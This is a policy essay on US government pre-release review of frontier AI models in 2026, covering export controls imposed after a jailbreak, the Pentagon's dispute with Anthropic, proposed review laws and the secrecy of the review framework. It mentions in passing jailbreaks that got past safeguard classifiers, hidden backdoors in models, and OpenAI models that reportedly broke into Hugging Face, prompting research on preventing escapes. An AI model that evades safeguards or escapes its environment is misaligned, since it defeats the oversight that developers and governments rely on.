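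Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department often uses such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

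It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software is not an export if no source code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

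On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong.

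Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside the testers, supply computing power, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. On paper, this is the kind of joint testing programme that CAISI had been running by agreement. But Anthropic cannot freely withdraw. Lutnick's letter said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

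The directive probably affected OpenAI too. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and it released the model publicly in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI had no published legal duty to agree, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market in one evening. Companies also knew about this when they later received the request to hold models back from AISI.

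The worst effect on joint investigations may be that people who find jailbreaks now know that telling the government could lead to a shutdown rather than a repair. Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it.

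Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first of these, since weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on ease, because it mostly involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. With a shared scale, officials and companies could at least see where they disagreed, though the scale would not settle how much weight each score deserves.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, but it matters for testing because it shows the consequences a company can face for refusing the department that includes the NSA. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

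US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court found these threats hard to reconcile, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors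 to do any business with it.

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that a hostile supplier could hide backdoors in one, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also complained that the company wanted a say in operations and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in one of them. An army does need to know its tools will work, and IARPA's research on backdoors shows how hard it is to rule out hidden behaviour in a large model.

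Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do for surveillance. It also said that it could not see, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against these technical claims and conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

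Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how much the wording mattered.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
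| Court | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. In Washington, a majority of the judges held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, regardless of what the Pentagon thought of Anthropic's opinions. The majority also held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" the model, even without a bad motive.

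Lin accepted that Anthropic could not alter an installed model, while Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both can be right, since a company that cannot alter an installed model can still train the next one to refuse. The Pentagon could notice this when it tested the new model, though its tests might miss a refusal that appeared only in unusual circumstances.

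Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was meant for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, a supplier that can push software updates might count as a risk because an update could manipulate the product. That is awkward for security work, because a company needs the same ability to repair its product quickly.

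Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

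The ban looked more like a penalty than a customer choosing another supplier. The Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, as Lin accepted, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon had only cancelled its contract, Anthropic's refusal would have lost it business in the ordinary way. But the ban also reached civilian agencies and private firms, and in March the National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, issued stop-work orders to the company. The government was also inconsistent about the danger, since the NSA obtained exceptions that let it use Mythos, according to Defense One.

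### Pressure on Meta and the White House accord

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House called on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing. Hale (2026) reported the appeal on 24 June in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. A public request is much milder than an order, and Meta could have refused it. But after what had happened to Anthropic that month, Meta could not be sure that some embarrassment would be the only consequence.

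The accord that Meta and five other companies signed with Trump in September is closer to voluntary. It sets no penalties, and Trump posted its text publicly on Truth Social. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but Microsoft is not among the signatories.

The accord also contains little that would help a government tester. None of its four controls gives an agency access to a model, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the text does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law, although Trump had promised earlier that day not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions.

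### Proposals to require review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write rules for the most capable models in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, MeriTalk reported. Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

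The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

The deadline protects companies from a review that never ends, but it might also encourage an overworked NSA to issue cautious recommendations on day 59 to avoid losing the chance to make any. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing from CAISI. If such repairs counted as substantial modifications and had to wait for a new review, users would be exposed for weeks. The Commerce Department could avoid this by exempting security fixes and letting the NSA examine them afterwards.

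In its June statement, Anthropic argued for a different kind of compulsion, in which the government could block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording.

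Amodei went further in November, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was shaping rules to suit itself.

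These plans would apply at different stages. Gottheimer and Lawler's plan would delay a model's release until the NSA had finished or run out of time. Anthropic's draft would let a release proceed unless a judge stopped it, so the government would need strong evidence early, perhaps before its testers had found the worst weaknesses. Amodei's proposal could stop a dangerous model before it was finished. That matters if the main fear is theft or escape, because a model can be stolen before its release.

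### The case for voluntary review

Voluntary testing can start quickly and change as models change. CAISI and OpenAI decided without a regulation that testing a product that browses the web required experts in both software flaws and hijacking. If Congress had specified the right tests in 2024, some would already be out of date. However, a law could let testers choose the tests, and companies' willingness to cooperate can also change quickly.

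In 2025 Anthropic gave government testers its design documents and a record of known vulnerabilities, so the testers knew where to look. A law can require a company to hand over documents, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer their concerns about the system. If the testers can also block the product, the company's lawyers may tell engineers to answer only the questions they are asked.

However, Anthropic promised the government more after the export directive than before it, so pressure can produce access. This is weak evidence about whether pressure produces candour, because Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to settle fast. It had already cooperated for nearly two years and had confidentially filed to go public.

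Opponents of compulsory review also fear licensing, because an agency that must approve every release can favour friendly companies or demand concessions on other matters. The Pentagon dispute makes this fear reasonable, since the government used a security power while bargaining over a contract. A small developer might also struggle with paperwork that Google could handle easily. But even without a licensing law, the government decided who could use Fable, and it did so by private letter, with less warning than a licensing process would normally give.

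### The case for compulsory review

Under a voluntary system, a developer can avoid CAISI, and one that has rushed its safeguards has more reason to do so than one that has tested them for months. Most of the leading American developers now take part, but they could still leave when a review threatened an important launch, which is when the public would most need the review. Gottheimer argues that private testers cannot replace CAISI's reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

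A law could also treat companies equally. In June the government restricted Fable over a jailbreak, even though other companies' models could produce similar results without being jailbroken. Competitors could not tell whether they would be restricted next. A published rule would make that easier to predict, although some uncertainty would remain if the NSA chose a secret threshold.

A statute can limit the agency as well as the company, by setting deadlines, requiring written reasons and providing an appeal. The NSA's part in reviewing models currently rests on an executive order that gives companies no enforceable rights. A company that expects the government to intervene anyway may be better off under a compulsory system with firm limits than under a voluntary one without them.

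Those limits would be effective only to the extent that courts were willing to enforce them. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its final ruling came more than six months after Anthropic filed. A frontier model may be a generation old by then, so an appeal would have to take days or weeks to be useful.

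Compulsory review by the NSA would also worsen the conflict over flaws that the agency wants to keep undisclosed. The agency would see every covered model before release and could recommend repairs for everything except the weakness it hoped to use. A law that requires companies to submit their models for review should therefore require the reviewer to report every vulnerability it finds, unless the equities process allows an exception.

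Perhaps the law should require less of companies than Gottheimer and Lawler propose, but give them more protection than they have now. Congress could require companies to provide access to the most capable models for a fixed period and to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and could give them a fast way to appeal. Sharing design documents and daily contact between engineers could remain voluntary, since compulsion is least likely to improve these.

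### Open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can respond to a reviewer's findings by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and keep using it. A review before publication is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, yet the White House has left open-weight models out of its testing programme.

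One practical reason may be that if any partner leaked the weights, all the selected partners would lose the head start the programme gives them before the public release. But that risk is a reason to test on the developer's own computers. An American company could let CAISI try to strip a model's safeguards, and see what the model could then do, before the company decides whether to publish it. CAISI could do this now by agreement, and Congress could require it.

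Neither approach can do much about a foreign developer that refuses to take part. American law cannot make a company in Beijing hand over a model before release, and the company has little reason to volunteer one to the NSA. Congress can restrict how Americans use the model after its release. Another bill, the CHINA FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This might protect the government from a backdoor, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a hospital.

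Open-weight models also limit what the government achieves by restricting closed ones. Kimi K2.7, from a family of Chinese models that anyone can download, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable had found. A foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable on 12 June could have used Kimi for that work the same evening. Restricting a closed model makes more sense while it can do something that no open-weight model can.

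CAISI can still test open-weight models as soon as they appear, without anyone's consent, and tell users what it finds. It can't make the developer fix them, but a hospital that learns of a weakness can isolate its copy or choose another model. Warnings about dangerous capabilities have to go instead to the people whose software the model could help attack. They need time to fix their systems, and with an open-weight model they may get none before attackers have the model too.

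## The case for secrecy and the case for public scrutiny

Outsiders usually can't check how a review went, whether the company submitted its model by choice or because a law required it. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Executive Order 14409 doesn't require the company or the government to publish the results, or even to say that a review took place. Some of this secrecy protects the public, since criminals could use a list of unrepaired flaws in a popular AI agent. But secrecy can also hide a careless test or a favour to a friendly company, and outsiders can't easily tell what is being withheld.

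### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, an *actor* has to explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or the general public can be a forum, and the consequences may be no worse than bad publicity.

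Suppose the NSA's director decides that a new model is not good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model, and a month later criminals use it to break into hospital computer systems. A congressional committee could hold the director to account if it knew about the decision, could see the test results and question the testers, and could then cut a budget or change the law. It can't do any of this if it never learns that the NSA tested the model.

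Publishing an agreement does not by itself make anyone accountable. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September is public, but it sets no penalties. Publication may still make the accord easier to enforce. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. A company is less likely to be punished for breaking an unpublished promise, because the public never relied on it.

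A secret programme can also be accountable if it answers to legislators or judges who are allowed to see its secrets. The public then has to trust those legislators or judges instead of judging the programme for itself.

Joint investigations also make it harder to assign responsibility, because the company and the agency are both answerable. If a serious flaw goes unrepaired, the company can say that the agency asked it to keep quiet, and the agency can say that repairs are the company's job. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Whoever reviews the case may blame the wrong one if they hear from only one of the two.

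### Four kinds of secrecy

*Classification* is the strictest kind of secrecy. Leaking classified information can be a crime, and judges seldom overrule the official who classified it. The NSA's benchmark for hacking ability is classified.

The law protects a company's valuable business information as a *trade secret* if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it from rivals. The design of a classifier or a record of its known weaknesses may well qualify. The company may publish its own secrets, as Anthropic did with part of its work on safeguards in 2025, but an official who learned the same information during a test could commit a crime by revealing it.

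*Exemptions from freedom of information law* let public bodies withhold documents that people request. Under the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and the requester can challenge a refusal in court. Britain has a similar law, but it does not cover GCHQ, and it exempts information that GCHQ supplies to other public bodies such as AISI.

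The last kind is *simply not publishing*. An agency can withhold an ordinary document without giving a reason, at least until someone asks for it. It can also avoid creating a document at all. In June, officials explained to Anthropic orally why they had restricted Fable 5, and nobody can request a record of a conversation that nobody wrote down. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators, among them Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, asked how the administration keeps records of the changes it asks companies to make to their models, including informal requests.

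### Three reasons for secrecy

The first reason for secrecy is that developers can train for a test they have seen. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, whose driving pattern was public, and to limit pollution properly only during the test. Researchers had already found that the cars polluted more when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI developer may even train on published test questions by accident.

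Details of a test may also help an adversary. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts this reason for classifying the benchmark. Someone who knew the benchmark's contents could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

Finally, companies share some information only in confidence. Anthropic probably would not have given testers its record of known vulnerabilities if it had expected the government to publish it.

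These reasons do not apply equally to everything that a joint investigation produces.

| Item | Could a developer train for it? | Would it help an attacker? | Would publication break a confidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test questions | Yes | Yes, if they draw on secret knowledge | Seldom |
| Threshold for a covered model | Yes, by aiming just below it | A little | No |
| Procedures | No | Hardly | Only if they describe a company's own security |
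| Names of participants | No | Perhaps, by showing where to find an unreleased model | Yes for a company's customers, less so for the company |
| Results | Only if they give away the questions | Yes, until the company repairs the flaw | Often |

The case for keeping test questions secret is strong. Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. If the threshold is a score on a secret test, an adversary would learn almost nothing from seeing it published, but it wouldn't help a developer much either. A description in words would be more useful, such as that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. An adversary would gain little from this, because AISI has already published which models can complete a 32-step attack on such a network.

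A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the White House intended to share the criteria and methods with the developers and researchers who need them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. The companies best able to manipulate the test may therefore already know the threshold, so keeping it from everyone else does little to prevent manipulation.

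The three reasons for secrecy have little to do with procedures, such as which officials decide, how long they have, whether a company can appeal, and what the government may do with the model afterwards. For example, knowing that officials have 30 days to decide wouldn't help a developer train a model to pass their tests.

Some developers announce that they have taken part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that the company had submitted its Astra model, and Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The "trusted partners" that get early access have a stronger case for privacy than developers do, because a list of their names would show thieves which banks and utilities have a powerful hacking model. But without any names, outsiders cannot check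 whether a bank got early access because millions of people depend on it or because it has political connections in Washington.

A company needs time to repair a flaw before the results come out. After the repair, the risk to users mostly disappears, although the company may still be embarrassed. With jailbreaks, however, a company can nearly always say that its repair is incomplete and that it is too early to publish. The fear that publicity would end cooperation seems exaggerated. AISI published its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI still gave AISI access to Astra before release.

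### A lesson from cryptography

In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people have to use a cipher system, so its design will probably leak, but its users can quickly replace a short key. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers were able to warn about the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the standard. NIST chose its main encryption standard, AES, through an open international competition, and the NSA later approved it for top secret information.

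*Kerckhoffs's principle* suggests publishing the procedures for reviewing AI models, which correspond to the design of the cipher, and protecting the questions, which correspond to the key. A good review would still work if people knew who runs it and how long it takes.

The comparison with ciphers also fails because knowing how a test works gives a fairly good idea of the questions, whereas knowing how a good cipher works gives no hint of the key. A developer who learns that the test involves breaking into a simulated bank can build simulated banks and train its model on them. Replacing a leaked key takes seconds, but writing new test questions may take experts months, and the physics of a nuclear weapon can't be replaced at all.

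No one has built AI safeguards that meet Kerckhoffs's standard of staying secure even when attackers know the design. CAISI and AISI could tailor their jailbreaks to Anthropic's classifiers partly because they had read the design documents. Safeguards that depend on attackers' ignorance are weak, but even the NSA keeps some of its ciphers secret, and publishing the documents would make the public less safe until someone builds better safeguards.

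### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was finished. The official declined to describe it and said that the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House was keeping the framework secret only by not publishing it, which is the weakest kind of secrecy.

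The five senators wrote on the same day. They asked what standards and legal authority applied to restricting a model, and how a company could appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak, a vulnerability the company could repair, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

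The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework from the public "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Parts of it soon leaked, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises the press reports. A covered model is a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could pose a risk to national security. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. During the review, the government would keep it in a high-security environment and log all access, and the company's own employees could make only limited use of it.

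These details matter for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Testing a nearly finished model shows how its safeguards will work for customers, but leaves little time to redesign them. If engineers have limited access to the model during the review, they may also have to wait until the review ends to start repairs. CAISI and AISI got good results in 2025 by letting companies repair a system and then attacking it again. Independent experts might have pointed this out if they had seen a draft.

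On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants, and for the same information about the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The export control bureau and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request within ten days, and the White House science office asked the group to send it another way.

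Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order a full reply by the end of the month. It argued that the information would soon lose its value, because a new model might go through the review every few weeks and California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. In its complaint, the group said it was asking only for procedures, terms and names that it believed were unclassified, not for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

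Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on 9 September in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for smaller government, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for national security or confidentiality, but wanted it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

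Later that month the lawsuit seemed to be heading for a compromise. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for both programmes

### The refusal of 30 October

The administration then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Such agreements usually commit an agency to search for records and answer by a certain date, but not to release records it considers exempt.

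The government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its *Vaughn index*, a list in which an agency must give its reasons for withholding each record.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
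| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 information sharing act; privileged communications |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 act; confidential business information |

The government said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", a much stronger claim than the official made in August. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the framework can't qualify if it is unclassified. The official may have been wrong or imprecise, or the government may have classified the text afterwards. The 2009 executive order on classification lets an agency do this even after it has received a request, if a senior official is personally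 involved.

The 2015 act is an odd fit for the framework, because it protects information that companies share with the government about threats, and the government wrote the framework itself. The privilege claim is easier to accept for the draft order, which contains discussion with government lawyers about legal authority, than for the framework, which officials had finished and presented to outsiders. The government might reply that a president's communications can be privileged even when final.

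The case for withholding the 28 messages is stronger. The government says that the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. A company doesn't want its rivals to read its customer list, and an attacker might use it to choose targets.

If the partners come from the AI companies' customer lists, a hospital that buys from none of them may have had little chance of being chosen. The earliest message is dated more than five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently approving partners before they had finished the rules.

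In the index, the only record that the government cites for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE is the draft from May, which is older than both. A president needs little authority to invite companies to volunteer, so this may not be a problem for the framework as written, but it would be if officials used the framework to hold back a release. The index also lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the Treasury, which houses the clearinghouse, was one of the four offices. Another agency may have the terms, or nobody may have written them down.

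The government also says it can't separate and release any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe about the framework, because the executive order gives the 30-day limit and the role of trusted partners, and newspapers have reported much of the rest. Even if the full text contains real secrets, the government should be able to release a version without the sensitive passages. As of its 6 November report, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

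### Companies that know the rules and those that don't

The government can defend keeping the framework secret on the grounds that it is voluntary, since citizens have a weaker claim to read the terms of voluntary cooperation than to read a law that binds people. The White House has also argued that some aspects of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI*. An official told Axios that the administration was working with many companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tportal reported.

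A legal analysis on Mondaq warns that taking part could become close to mandatory in practice. That would weaken the first of these arguments, because the public has a stronger claim to read a framework the more it works like a law.

Smaller developers object that they can't see rules their largest competitors know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the draft before officials completed it. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room, and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A small company with a promising model therefore can't tell whether to prepare for a 30-day delay. OpenAI may also be unsure, but it can ask the people who wrote the rules.

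Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, so this is not purely a matter of size. But companies could attend only if they were invited.

Exclusion from the framework spares developers of open-weight models a review and might help them catch up with the leaders, but they worry that customers may come to regard the reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid the others. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's system and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Objections to the secrecy therefore come from people who want less regulation as well as from those who want more.

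Secrecy also makes independent testers' work harder. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, researchers began working on ways to prevent further escapes. Protect Democracy argues that these researchers can't know whether the government's review already tests for this behaviour, so they may duplicate its work or recommend protections that conflict with it.

The U.S. Senate letter also argues that customers who can't predict when the government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one. The senators point out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the U.S. government restricted Anthropic's models in June. The rise may have had other causes, but the worry is sensible, since a hospital that builds its systems on a model needs to know that the model will stay available.

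Protect Democracy raises the possibility of undue influence, but none of this shows that officials have favoured anyone. If the government is choosing partners fairly, it could show this more convincingly by publishing its criteria than by withholding 46 pages of messages.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations, including reports in September 2025 and May 2026 on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Businesses could use these reports to decide whether a model was safe to install.

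The US government became less open about this testing in May 2026. Within a week of announcing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that the White House had ordered the removal. They also said that in June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued to test models internally.

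On 8 November, AP reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had not answered specific questions about the centre. The White House did not explain the halt. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" and said that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. The order had given the NSA and other agencies until the start of August to decide which information about hacking ability to classify, and a pause might have made sense until then.

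Congress's questions about this began before August, the date AP gives. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA and praised its expertise, but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

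Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department on 13 August to justify the halt. Khanna (2026) was particularly concerned that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". His letter also shows that the halt was not complete, because it cites an assessment by CAISI and AISI that was published on NIST's website in July. The two bodies found that the safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

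The usual reasons for secrecy are weak for reports like that one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so CAISI owes the model's developer no confidentiality. Attackers can also look for the same weaknesses themselves. CAISI could leave out its questions and describe only what it found.

For American models, the halt leaves the companies in control of what the public hears. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it said that CAISI's researchers had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. That may be what they thought, but CAISI did not publish a report that customers could compare with Anthropic's account. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI has much less money and fewer staff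 than AISI, so it may have found nothing that AISI missed. It may also have found flaws that the companies chose not to mention.

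## How secret investigations can be held to account

When the public can't see a test, someone with permission to see it has to check it on the public's behalf. Congress, inspectors general and the courts already do this for other secret programmes. To hold anyone to account in Bovens's sense, they need enough information to ask good questions and some way to impose consequences.

### Committees, inspectors general and courts

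| Body | What it can see | Whom it tells | What it can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The intelligence committees of Congress | Classified briefings and documents, which the law obliges intelligence agencies to supply | Mainly their own members and cleared staff; the public through open hearings and declassified reports | Subpoenas, budgets and changes in the law |
| An agency's inspector general | Nearly all of the agency's records and staff | The agency's head and Congress; the public through unclassified versions | Very little directly, but can make recommendations and refer crimes to prosecutors |
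| A federal court | What the two sides submit, including secret documents that a judge can read in private | Both sides, and the public through a ruling that may have passages blacked out | Orders that agencies and companies must obey |

The committees depend on officials telling them the truth. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden sat on the intelligence committee and knew this was false, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's collection of phone records.

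Oversight of joint work on AI models is also split among several committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, but CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and GOLD EAGLE to the Treasury. Even the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee had to ask in a public letter how the administration decided to restrict a model. As Protect Democracy argues, Congress can't properly oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen.

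Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material from GCHQ and the other agencies, but the prime minister controls when the committee's reports are published. The committee sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and it was published nine months later, after a general election. AISI answers to ordinary parliamentary committees, which do not normally see secret material.

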